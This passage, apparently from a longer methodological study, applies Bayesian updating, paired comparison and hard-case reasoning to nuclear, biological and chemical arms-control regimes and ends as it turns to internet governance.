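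Vaynman and Volpe's theory that nuclear technology was isolated enough to inspect safely is compatible with some worry about industrial espionage. The theory allows for some risk to industry and holds that governments care most about their military secrets, so it implies that the worry would be limited and that narrower access could settle it. Coercion by the superpowers can also explain the objection, because a government that disliked the treaty for reasons of status might well have used industrial espionage as a respectable excuse.

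Bayesian updating puts a number on how much such evidence should change a researcher's mind. Let *p* be the probability of the isolation theory before looking at the evidence, *a* the chance of finding the evidence if that theory is true, and *b* the chance of finding it if the rival is true. If these are the only two possibilities, the new probability is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose that a West German objection of this kind had a 0.7 chance of appearing if isolation was the main reason for accepting inspections, and a 0.4 chance if collusion was. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the objection raises the probability of the isolation explanation to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.20), or about 64 per cent. The first table uses the same numbers for a straw-in-the-wind test. They are illustrative guesses, and other reasonable guesses give different results.

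| Chance under isolation | Chance under collusion | Starting probability of isolation | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 50% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 50% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 50% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 80% | 88% |

The second row assumes that West Germany would have raised the issue whatever its real motive. The fourth assumes that an isolated technology should have caused less alarm, so the same document slightly lowers the probability of the isolation theory. Two researchers can therefore agree on the facts and still revise their confidence in the theory in opposite directions, but the calculation shows them where they disagree.

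With more than two theories, the probability of each depends on all the others. Suppose all four explanations start at 25 per cent, and the chance of the objection is 0.7 under isolation, 0.6 under concessions, 0.4 under collusion and 0.3 under the norm. The objection then raises isolation to only 35 per cent and concessions to 30. The calculation also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, although West Germany could have given in to pressure on the treaty as a whole while bargaining over what inspectors would see.

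The limits on access are a second piece of evidence, but they were a response to the objection and so may not be independent of it. If they were independent, and had a 0.6 chance of appearing under isolation and 0.3 under collusion, they would raise the probability of the isolation theory from 64 to 78 per cent. But once an important ally had complained, negotiators may have been likely to accommodate it under either theory, in which case the limits add much less. A private West German assessment of the narrower inspections would be stronger evidence. The isolation theory would gain a lot if officials wrote that they could now accept the inspections, and would lose almost as much if they wrote that the espionage issue had served its purpose.

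### What changed after the Baruch Plan

The same technology had produced a different outcome two decades earlier. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to the production of bomb material. The American officials and scientists behind the original proposal had concluded that inspections alone wouldn't work, because much of the process was the same for power and for bombs. Baruch added that no state should be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was in place.

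The Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones before setting up controls. It also objected to foreign inspectors and to an authority in which the United States and its friends would have a majority. In December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

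Factors that were the same in 1946 and 1968 cannot by themselves explain why states reached agreement only in 1968. Both schemes offered the benefits of peaceful nuclear use, so that offer was not enough to produce agreement. Civilian and military nuclear activities were also hard to tell apart in both periods, but this did not prevent agreement in 1968.

The biggest difference between the Baruch Plan and the NPT was who would have to admit inspectors. The Baruch Plan would have opened the Soviet Union to them when its military weakness and its bomb project were closely guarded secrets. The NPT required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The Soviet government welcomed inspectors in West Germany but did not admit the IAEA to any of its own plants until the 1980s. This is hard to explain with the isolation of the technology alone. It fits much better with Coe and Vaynman's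 broader argument about transparency and security, in which the danger of an inspection also depends on the state being inspected.

Other conditions also changed between 1946 and 1968. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its chance of getting the bomb. By 1968 both superpowers had large arsenals, which the NPT let them keep. There were now civilian power stations to inspect, separate from weapons plants, and the IAEA had several years of experience inspecting them. Comparing the two dates cannot separate the effects of so many changes. The agreements also differed in kind, since the Baruch Plan would have disarmed a nuclear power and the NPT did not disarm any.

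It is also unclear how close the plan came to succeeding. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which covers 1944 to 1951, found that a radical scheme for international control could win broad support, but that the support was tenuous and at times cynical. It also found that secrecy probably did harm, and that policymakers muddled through more than they followed a grand strategy. If American leaders expected the Soviet Union to refuse and put the plan forward partly for show, its failure is weaker evidence of Soviet fear of inspectors. A researcher would then want to know what American leaders were privately prepared to concede.

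### Did the treaty restrain anyone?

The reasons states joined the treaty don't show whether joining stopped them from building bombs. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. But this doesn't prove that the treaty worked, because it may have attracted mainly states that would have gone without the bomb anyway. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* cites Richard Betts, who considered the treaty an effect of non-proliferation rather than its cause.

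An invented example shows how comparing a treaty's members with outsiders can mislead. Of 100 states, 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons, and all of them join the treaty. Four of the 20 interested states also join. Half of the interested members and half of the interested outsiders then start a weapons programme, which gives two programmes among the 84 members and eight among the 16 outsiders. Outsiders are about twenty times as likely as members to have a programme, even though the treaty did not change any state's behaviour.

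A second essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes three types of member. Some never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined because of pressure or the offer of civilian technology, and then found it hard to pursue. In the third group, one government joined and a later one regretted it. Iran could belong to this group, since it ratified the treaty in 1970 under the Shah. The data can't show which type a state is, because every government has a reason to claim it never wanted the bomb.

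Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to overcome this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then compared members and non-members that were otherwise alike in a given year. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. If these rates stayed constant for ten years, about half of the non-members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point, compared with 11 per cent of the members.

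According to CSIS, Fuhrmann and Lupu counted 13 earlier quantitative studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Because there have been so few nuclear programmes, and so much secrecy about when they began, recoding a handful of events can change a finding.

The main objection to Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is that matching can account only for what researchers can measure. A government that secretly wants the bomb will hide it, so two countries that look alike in the data may have quite different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to reverse their result, and found that it would have to be quite strong. This suggests that moderate errors would not reverse the result. But a strong hidden factor is plausible here, because intentions are the most important cause of a nuclear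 programme.

American pressure could be one such factor if it led states both to join the treaty and to stop their programmes. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975 but kept trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. It cancelled the purchase in early 1976 under American pressure. The data count South Korea as a member that stopped its programme, although ratification had not made it stop. The threat of sanctions may therefore account for part of the difference between members and non-members.

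The treaty's defenders can cite its inspections. CSIS argues that IAEA safeguards revealed information about programmes in North Korea and Iran that other governments could act on, and that the risk of discovery deters states from starting a programme. But Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member under inspection. Coalition forces found it in 1991, when it may have been less than a year from a first test. The inspectors had been checking the sites that Iraq declared. The IAEA then began checking whether states had declared everything, and in 1997 it approved an additional agreement with wider powers. It still largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

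The treaty could also be useful even if it only sorted states by their intentions. Kaplow (2015) argues that membership in the various non-proliferation agreements helps reveal what a state wants, and that other governments use this information when they decide whom to punish. A state that stays outside the agreements attracts attention. Sorting would then help limit proliferation without changing the intentions of the states that join.

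Process tracing could identify governments that wanted to keep the option of a bomb but gave it up because of the treaty. The best evidence would be a cabinet paper, written after ratification, in which officials rejected a weapons programme because inspectors would find it. If several states capable of building a bomb open their archives, and the records contain only military or financial reasons for not building one, the case that the treaty restrained states will be weaker than it appears from the statistics.

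### The record up to late 2026

Do Hung Viet, president of the failed review conference of May 2026, said that nobody had blocked consensus. But according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026), he called a clause saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons "a very important reason" for the failure. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) likewise attributed the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States had insisted on including. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blamed the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of disarmament.

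A failed review conference is a poor measure of the NPT's strength, because the conference works by consensus and a dispute between two members can prevent agreement. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each ended in deadlock over a single regional issue. Elbahtimy writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the parties came remarkably close to agreement in 2026.

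The dispute over Iran is more informative. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA has been unable to enter the bombed sites since the first attacks, although its inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in September 2026. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. With further enrichment, that could be enough for as many as ten weapons. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where the material is now.

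In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes a November report in which the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. This gap in verification does not prove that Iran is building a bomb. On 15 November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused access until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. He added that the request for inspections was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

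Gharibabadi's remark, like the West German objection of 1967, is weak evidence of motive, because a government that feared a damage assessment would say the same thing as one that was hiding uranium. Access to Bushehr is consistent with both motives, since Bushehr was not bombed and is not where the agency last located the uranium. A better test would be whether Iran would let inspectors measure the uranium at an undamaged site of its own choosing, which would disclose nothing about the effect of American bombs. Even a refusal would be ambiguous, though, because Iran could reasonably fear that its enemies would learn where to strike next.

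If Iran sincerely fears an attack on the sites it opens to inspectors, the isolation theory would hold only where states do not expect such attacks. Iran's nuclear technology is as separate from the rest of its economy and armed forces as it was before 2025, but war has made inspecting it more dangerous. Coe and Vaynman's argument about transparency and security already covers cases where states expect an attack.

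The years after the Cold War matter more for the collusion theory than 2026 does. China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined the treaty in the 1990s, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, although there were no longer two superpowers to enforce it. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that the end of the Cold War strengthened non-proliferation because states that held out could no longer play one superpower off against the other. On this view, the regime needs a powerful enforcer but not two that collude. The attacks on Iran show that the United States is still willing to enforce non-proliferation, at a very high cost. If more states seek the bomb while the great powers are divided, the collusion theory will look more plausible.

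The concessions theory has to explain why states stay in a bargain that the nuclear powers are not keeping. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Geo News reports that the conference's final draft no longer called on the two countries to negotiate a successor. Yet North Korea is still the only state to have announced withdrawal from the NPT. Most members may have cared less about disarmament than their statements implied, or they may value their neighbours' restraint enough to stay even if the nuclear powers do not disarm.

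The norm has held up in one respect. Iran still denies wanting a bomb and said in November that it was meeting its obligations to the IAEA, and a state that defends itself this way acknowledges the rule. But the conference's draft also lost its expression of concern about North Korea, which has tested nuclear weapons openly, and a norm weakens if other states stop objecting to violations. If Iran openly decided to build a bomb and other members protested little, that would be much stronger evidence against the norm than three failed conferences.

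## Comparing two similar cases: biological and chemical weapons

The Baruch Plan and the NPT concerned the same technology, but too much else had changed between 1946 and 1968 for a comparison to isolate one cause. Paired comparison is meant to avoid this problem. The researcher chooses two cases that are alike in most respects but ended differently, then looks for what explains the different outcomes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are an obvious pair. Both ban a whole class of weapons, both deal with dual-use technologies, and nearly every state belongs to both, but only the chemical convention has an inspectorate.

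### The method of difference

Suppose two fishing treaties have the same members, cover the same sea and date from the same year, but only one provides for inspectors. If the only other difference is that the inspected treaty covers a more valuable fish, the value of the catch must be at least part of the reason that treaty has inspectors. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this reasoning the method of difference.

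Two real cases rarely differ in only one respect. Gisselquist (2014), in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, explains that when several possible causes vary with the outcome, the pair shows only that the cause is among them. She calls such a design indeterminate and advises against using one pair to test rival explanations. Researchers can learn more by combining pairs or by comparing one case at different dates.

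She also quotes a warning from the methodologists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba that the worst mistake is to choose cases in which the cause and the outcome already vary together as the hypothesis predicts. Specialists know how the two conventions differ, so a researcher who thinks industry decides whether inspections are possible might pick this pair because it fits that view. The comparison is fairer if it includes explanations the researcher doesn't favour.

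### Verification under each convention

Members of the biological convention can pursue a suspicion in two ways. They can consult one another under Article V or complain to the United Nations Security Council under Article VI, as Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) describes. The Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, even one into their own conduct. No state used Article VI until 2022, when Russia complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia proposed. Members have also exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories since 1987, but many states don't submit them.

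Members of the chemical convention must declare their chemical weapons and the plants that could make them. Inspectors watch the destruction of stocks and visit civilian plants. Vaynman and Volpe describe three lists that grade chemicals by their peaceful uses. The nerve agent sarin, which has almost no peaceful uses, is on the strictest list, while the most lenient covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, although none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The inspected state may lock data in a safe or cover equipment to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

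### How states negotiated them

Diplomats had long discussed biological and chemical weapons together. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Britain proposed separating them and dealing with biological weapons first. The Soviet Union and many non-aligned states objected, according to NTI, an American non-profit focused on weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union argued that earlier agreements had treated the weapons together. President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, without waiting for other states, and the United States then gathered support for the British plan. The Soviet Union later dropped its objection. On 5 August 1971 the superpowers submitted identical draft treaties, as they had done with the NPT four years earlier.

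Non-aligned states had asked for strict verification, but the superpowers left it out of the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Nicholas Sims, who attributes the omission to Moscow's refusal to accept inspectors on its territory. Washington also had a low opinion of the weapons, which made cheating seem unlikely and fits Nixon's decision to renounce them. Wright reads that decision as a compromise in which the United States gave up the weapons of least military use and kept the option of using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

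Talks on a complete ban on chemical weapons began in 1980 and took over a decade. Western governments insisted on inspections, which the Soviet Union accepted in 1987. Negotiators then had to work out how to inspect thousands of civilian plants without exposing trade secrets. Chemical companies in many countries already had government inspectors in their plants, and the companies helped write procedures that protected confidential information.

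### Five candidate causes

The history suggests at least five reasons why only the later convention has inspectors.

| Candidate cause | How it could lead to inspections | Biological weapons, 1972 | Chemical weapons, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishability | Inspectors can tell a weapons plant from a civilian one | Low | Low, but a useful arsenal is bulky |
| Military value | States have more reason to cheat, so they demand stronger checks | Low, in American eyes | Higher, after heavy use in the First World War and the Iran–Iraq war |
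| Interests of industry | Companies accept inspectors | Few companies had yet faced the question | Companies helped to write the procedures |
| End of the Cold War | Moscow stops refusing inspectors | Superpower rivalry continued | Moscow had accepted inspections |
| Lessons from the earlier treaty | States have seen what happens without inspections | No comparable treaty existed | Western governments suspected Soviet cheating |

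Some entries in the comparison depend on definitions. The end of the Cold War could explain why the Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1987 if it means the thaw under Gorbachev, but not if it means the Soviet collapse in 1991.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all five conditions were present in 1993 and none in 1972. Any one of them, or any combination, could have been enough to produce an inspectorate, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible explanations. Both cases fit all 31. More detail about the two conventions might make some explanations more plausible, but the comparison alone gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

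### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 provides an earlier comparison. In it, states promised not to use chemical or biological weapons in war. The Protocol had no verification, although gas had caused about a million casualties in the First World War. High military value was therefore not enough to produce inspections of chemical weapons.

The protocol banned only the use of the weapons, which weakens that inference. States could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate with them. A ban on use needs inspectors much less than a ban on possession does, because soldiers notice when an enemy uses gas. For a strict comparison, the researcher would need a proposal from the 1920s to ban possession of chemical weapons, and the reasons governments gave for rejecting it.

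The protocol condemned both weapons decades before either convention, so a norm against both cannot explain why only chemical weapons later became subject to international inspection. A defender of the norm theory could reply that people found germs more repugnant than gas, and that governments therefore thought a ban on germs needed less checking. If so, officials should have said this in private between 1969 and 1971, but the evidence above shows them dismissing germs as militarily useless.

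### The change in biology after 1953

Vaynman and Volpe treat modern biotechnology as highly integrated into the civilian economy from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. They argue that inspections would have exposed too many commercial secrets. But by their own account, commercial interest grew mainly after 1973, when researchers developed a technique for moving genes between organisms. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982 and had approved more than 125 by 2000.

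Negotiators finished the biological convention in 1971, before the genetic engineering industry existed. Makers of vaccines and antibiotics had secrets too, but the secrets of genetic engineering cannot explain why the convention lacked inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe cite the political scientist Gregory Koblentz for the view that the drafters already saw how intrusive inspections of a spreading technology would have to be. Statements by the drafters would make this more convincing. The choice of date also affects the wider data set, since starting the later period in 1973 would remove the only treaty from Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

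### The collapse of the verification protocol in 2001

Members of the biological convention later tried to add a way to check compliance. In September 1994, a special conference agreed on a mandate to negotiate measures to strengthen the convention (Dando and Whitby 2025), and talks on a legally binding protocol began the next year. Brugger reports in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* that the chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text in March 2001. The text would have created an organisation to visit declared laboratories and investigate suspected violations.

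On 23 and 24 July, speakers for over 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported the text as the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it the next day. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001), he objected that the protocol would provide weak verification, expose business secrets and put national security at risk. Wasil and colleagues mention the first two objections. The Acronym Institute reported that the United States had rejected any legally binding protocol, not only this draft.

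By then the Cold War had ended, and governments knew that the Soviet Union had cheated on the convention. If the other conditions had not changed since 1972, the end of the Cold War and the lesson of Soviet cheating cannot have been enough, either separately or together. This removes three of the 31 explanations. If distinguishability was equally low for both weapons, as Vaynman and Volpe judge, every explanation that includes it fails too. That leaves 12, all of which include military value or the interests of industry.

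The Soviet programme had also shown that a major power saw great military value in biological weapons. If we therefore count military value as present in 2001, only eight explanations remain, and each includes industry's interests. This fits Vaynman and Volpe's account, in which chemical companies, whose technology was mature, accepted inspections, while biotechnology companies strongly opposed them.

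However, this process of elimination works only if one of the listed factors caused the talks to fail. George W. Bush had become president in January 2001 and had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, so the talks may have failed more because his new administration disliked such treaties. American records from the late 1990s could help settle this. If the previous administration had privately reached the same conclusion about the biological weapons protocol, the change of president mattered less.

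The national security objection may have been more than a cover for commercial interests. In September 2001, The New York Times revealed secret American research on defence against germ weapons. In one project, officials had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to see whether anyone would notice. Inspectors might have exposed work like this. The project also shows that distinguishability was low in practice.

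The public support for the text is also hard to interpret. The Acronym Institute reported that some delegates suspected certain governments of endorsing it to "score cheap points" because they expected the United States to reject it. Defenders of the American decision argued that the talks would have stalled anyway, since some participants wanted to weaken the convention. But not all American experts agreed with the rejection. Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) includes a summary of congressional testimony by another ambassador, James Leonard, who favoured completing the protocol despite its imperfections.

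The absence of inspectors therefore seems to have had different causes at different times. In 1972 the Soviet Union refused them and the United States saw little need for them. In 2001 the United States was the obstacle, as it had far more biological research to protect. A researcher who records both cases as "no inspectorate" and looks for a single cause will misread at least one of them.

### The secret Soviet programme

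The Soviet Union began expanding its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the convention. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, claimed that the programme had prepared plague and smallpox for use in missiles.

The first strong hint came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect the compound, so the dispute lasted more than a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, the year Alibek left for the United States.

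The case is strong evidence that a large violation can go undetected under a ban without inspections. It is weaker evidence that inspectors would have found the programme, since the work looked like ordinary medical research and routine visits would have covered only the sites Moscow declared. American and British experts who toured several Biopreparat institutes in January 1991 saw enough, despite evasion, to convince them that the programme was offensive, but Pasechnik had already told their governments where to look.

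Iraq provides better evidence that biological inspections can succeed. After the 1991 war, United Nations inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced germs and toxins in bulk. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them only in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected. Iraq had been defeated and could not refuse the inspectors, so their success shows that such inspections are technically possible, but not that governments would agree to them.

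The programme's secrecy suggests that Soviet leaders expected condemnation if the programme were discovered, which fits the norm theory. But a government might also hide a weapon so that its rivals don't build one in response. Soviet officials' private reasons could show which fear was stronger. In either case, the norm didn't stop them from making the weapons.

### Chemical attacks in Syria

Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. By June 2014, international inspectors had supervised the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But by then the Syrian government had begun dropping chlorine from helicopters. In April 2017 it used sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people.

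Joint investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several of these attacks. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in 2017. The OPCW's members then gave its own staff the power to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility until it fell in December 2024.

The inspectors could confirm that Syria had destroyed what it declared but not that the declaration was complete. Some of the arsenal remained after Assad fell. The British FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026 and the restoration of Syria's rights. It added that investigators still had to examine past use and identify the perpetrators. Chlorine posed a separate problem. Cities need it to purify water, so a state can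 keep it legally and later put it in bombs.

Under any treaty, using weapons is easier to detect than producing them. Syria used its chemical weapons, leaving victims and soil samples, whereas the Soviet Union mainly researched and stored biological ones. The two cases therefore do not show that inspections work, even though investigators identified the Syrian attacks within a few years and the Soviet programme stayed hidden for almost two decades. A fairer comparison would be between two secret production programmes, one with inspections and one without.

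Syria shows more clearly that detecting a violation doesn't necessarily stop it. The attacks continued after investigators had blamed the government, which Russia protected in the Security Council. Assad's denials and the suspension of Syria's rights suggest that the taboo still influenced what governments said, but for years it didn't restrain a government fighting for survival. In the same statement, Britain calls Russia the greatest threat to the convention and accuses it of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia denies this, and Britain supports Ukraine, so the findings of the OPCW's laboratories are better evidence than either government's claims.

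### When one regime copies another

Mill's method treats each case as an independent test. The biological and chemical weapons conventions are linked, because Article IX of the biological convention commits its members to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. Negotiating the bans separately also let states agree first on the one that seemed to need less verification. The conventions may therefore differ partly because of how diplomats divided the work.

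The anthropologist Edward Tylor ran into this difficulty in 1889 when he compared marriage customs across several hundred societies. Francis Galton pointed out that some of the societies might have copied their customs from others, and so would not be independent evidence. Researchers still call this Galton's problem.

Copying is common in technology governance. Like the IAEA, the OPCW has a conference of all members, a smaller governing council and a secretariat under a director-general. The OPCW in turn influenced the failed biological protocol. Borrowing continued in August 2026, when India presented a proposal to the biological convention's working group. Much of the proposal's wording came from earlier review conferences or the chemical convention, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Sometimes the same people negotiate on both weapons. Mahley,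 for example, was the American special negotiator for chemical and biological arms control.

A formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *r*, they carry roughly as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent cases. With five regimes and an invented correlation of 0.5, the result is 5 / 3, or about 1.7. A researcher who finds the same feature in all five might have little more evidence than one regime would provide.

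The correlation is hard to measure with so few regimes, but researchers can trace which provisions negotiators copied and which they changed. Changes are more informative because someone had to argue for them, whereas negotiators may have kept a provision out of habit or to avoid reopening old arguments. Managed access, for instance, departed from proposals for "anytime, anywhere" inspections, and the reasons for that change show what governments feared.

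Learning is harder to separate from the other causes. Western demands for chemical inspections in the 1980s followed the suspicions about Sverdlovsk, which fits the idea that governments had learned from the biological convention. But these governments may have wanted inspections because chemical weapons were more useful than biological ones. If learning mattered, officials should have cited the biological convention when explaining their demands, and the demands should have become firmer after 1979.

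### The talks in late 2026

Members of the biological convention are again negotiating over verification. CBW Events recorded that the United States proposed a working group on further measures in 2021, and the 2022 review conference created one. The conference's president, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, said this broke a 21-year deadlock, according to a United Nations transcript. The group holds its final session from 7 to 11 December 2026 and is due to report to a review conference in 2027.

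By the end of August, negotiators had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events. The figure overstates how close they are to a final agreement, because their agreement to each paragraph is provisional and lapses if the whole document fails. They still disagreed on whether verification arrangements might be legally binding and on when decisions should need consensus. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that controls on exports of biological materials and equipment remained deeply contested. Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions, and the United States questioned several provisions in August.

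The draft would set up one body for scientific advice, another for cooperation on peaceful uses, and an open-ended group to discuss verification, but it would not create an inspectorate. A facilitator explained in another United Nations transcript that the group could discuss prohibited activities, quantities of germs and toxins, and equipment.

Bencini warned in August that failure could undo several years of work. A few delegates were privately asking whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, considers the Geneva Protocol the obvious choice, because its ban on use would cover investigations of alleged attacks. Agreement on the current draft would hardly test Vaynman and Volpe's theory, because a promise to discuss verification would not open any laboratory to inspectors. The theory would be in doubt if the United States and other countries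 with large biotechnology industries later accepted mandatory inspections of commercial laboratories.

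## Using a hard case: internet and cyber rules

Biotechnology is a most-likely case for Vaynman and Volpe's theory. If dual use blocks inspections anywhere, it should block them there, so the theory would be badly damaged if it failed in that case. A least-likely case, or hard case, is one where researchers expect the theory to fail, so success there is stronger evidence for it. Levy calls this reasoning the "Sinatra inference", after the lyric "If I can make it there, I'll make it anywhere".

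Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis used both ideas. One theory, which treats a government as a single rational decision-maker, should be most accurate in a crisis that threatens national survival. Two rival theories stress organisational routines and bargaining among officials, which should matter more in everyday business. Allison found that the evidence contradicted many predictions of the first theory and fitted the other two. Levy points out that the same finding would have been unsurprising in a study of a government budget.

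Bayes' rule shows when a hard case should carry extra weight. The table uses invented probabilities and starts from even odds between a theory and its rival.

| Type of case | Chance of the outcome if the theory is true | Chance if the rival is true | Belief in the theory if the outcome occurs | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the theory, harder for the rival | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
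| Easy for both | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Equally hard for both | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Success in the first case raises belief in the theory a lot, while failure lowers it only a little. The reverse is true in the second case. The outcome in the third case is just as surprising as in the first, but it provides no evidence for the theory because the rival theory explains it equally well.

### What makes a case hard

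In *Hard Thinking about Hard and Easy Cases in Security Studies* (2015), Aaron Rapport counted at least 36 articles in the journal *Security Studies* since 1997 that explicitly used this logic. The labels usually seemed plausible, but on closer examination it was often unclear whether the cases were as hard as claimed. In the 1990s, for example, constructivists, who explain states' behaviour by norms and identity, presented military security as a hard case for their theories. Critics replied that the constructivists had chosen easy cases.

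Rapport distinguishes two ways of justifying the label. Some researchers list conditions in the case that work against the predicted outcome. Others use Bayesian reasoning and ask what they already had reason to expect. A researcher who only lists conditions may end up with a case like the one in the table's third row.

McKeown (2016), in *Article Review 56*, writes that Rapport's method requires a theory to provide clear probabilities or firm laws and to be simple enough to yield one expected outcome. If the theory includes causes with opposing effects, it must also specify the strength of each. Most theories of international politics predict only that something becomes more or less likely. Rapport himself concluded that critics can usually find reasonable grounds to dispute whether a case is hard.

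McKeown adds that initial opinions matter more in case studies than in statistics, since there are too few cases to outweigh them. If one researcher gives a theory a 10 per cent chance of being true and another gives it 90 per cent, one success in the table's first type of case would raise their estimates to 40 and 98 per cent. The sceptic would need three independent successes of this type to pass 90 per cent, and there may not be three such cases in technology governance. McKeown thinks case studies are better at uncovering how outcomes come about than at testing theories.

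George and Bennett advise researchers to identify whether a case is most-likely, least-likely or crucial for each theory they test. This requires knowing beforehand which causes the theory relies on, whether they are present in the case, and what a rival theory predicts.

### Drezner's four outcomes

Private bodies built much of the internet and still run most of it, so it looks like a hard case for any theory in which states make the rules. The political scientist Daniel Drezner chose to study it partly for this reason. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he wrote that his book *All Politics Is Global* examined the internet and finance because scholars assumed that globalisation was strongest there.

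Drezner defines great powers by the size of the markets they regulate. In 2007 he counted two, the United States and the European Union. In a review that shares the title of Drezner's book, *All Politics Is Global*, Bach (2007) reports that each had a market of more than $10 trillion and that together they took 41 per cent of world imports. Krasner's theory was mainly about whose preferred rule prevails, but Drezner also asks whether the great powers want a common rule at all.

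Whether great powers can agree on a common rule depends on adjustment costs, the costs of changing existing laws and business practices. Suppose a common rule is worth 10 units to each of two great powers, and one of them would have to change its law. If the change costs 4, both can gain. If it costs 25, no deal is possible, because that power would have a net loss of 15 and the other could offer at most its gain of 10 as compensation. Drezner calls the set of agreements that both would accept a bargaining core, and he considers its existence a "necessary and sufficient condition" for effective global governance.

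Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, summarised the theory's four outcomes in the Internet Governance Project's *Drezner Muffs Internet Governance* (2007).

| The great powers | Other states | Outcome | Drezner's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Mostly go along | Harmonised standards, which nearly everyone follows | The internet's technical rules |
| Agree | Object | Club standards, which the powers set in a smaller body and press on others | Banking and financial codes |
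| Disagree | Line up behind one or the other | Rival standards | Genetically modified food |
| Disagree | Are widely divided | Sham standards, which nobody enforces | Internet content |

### Is the internet hard for this theory?

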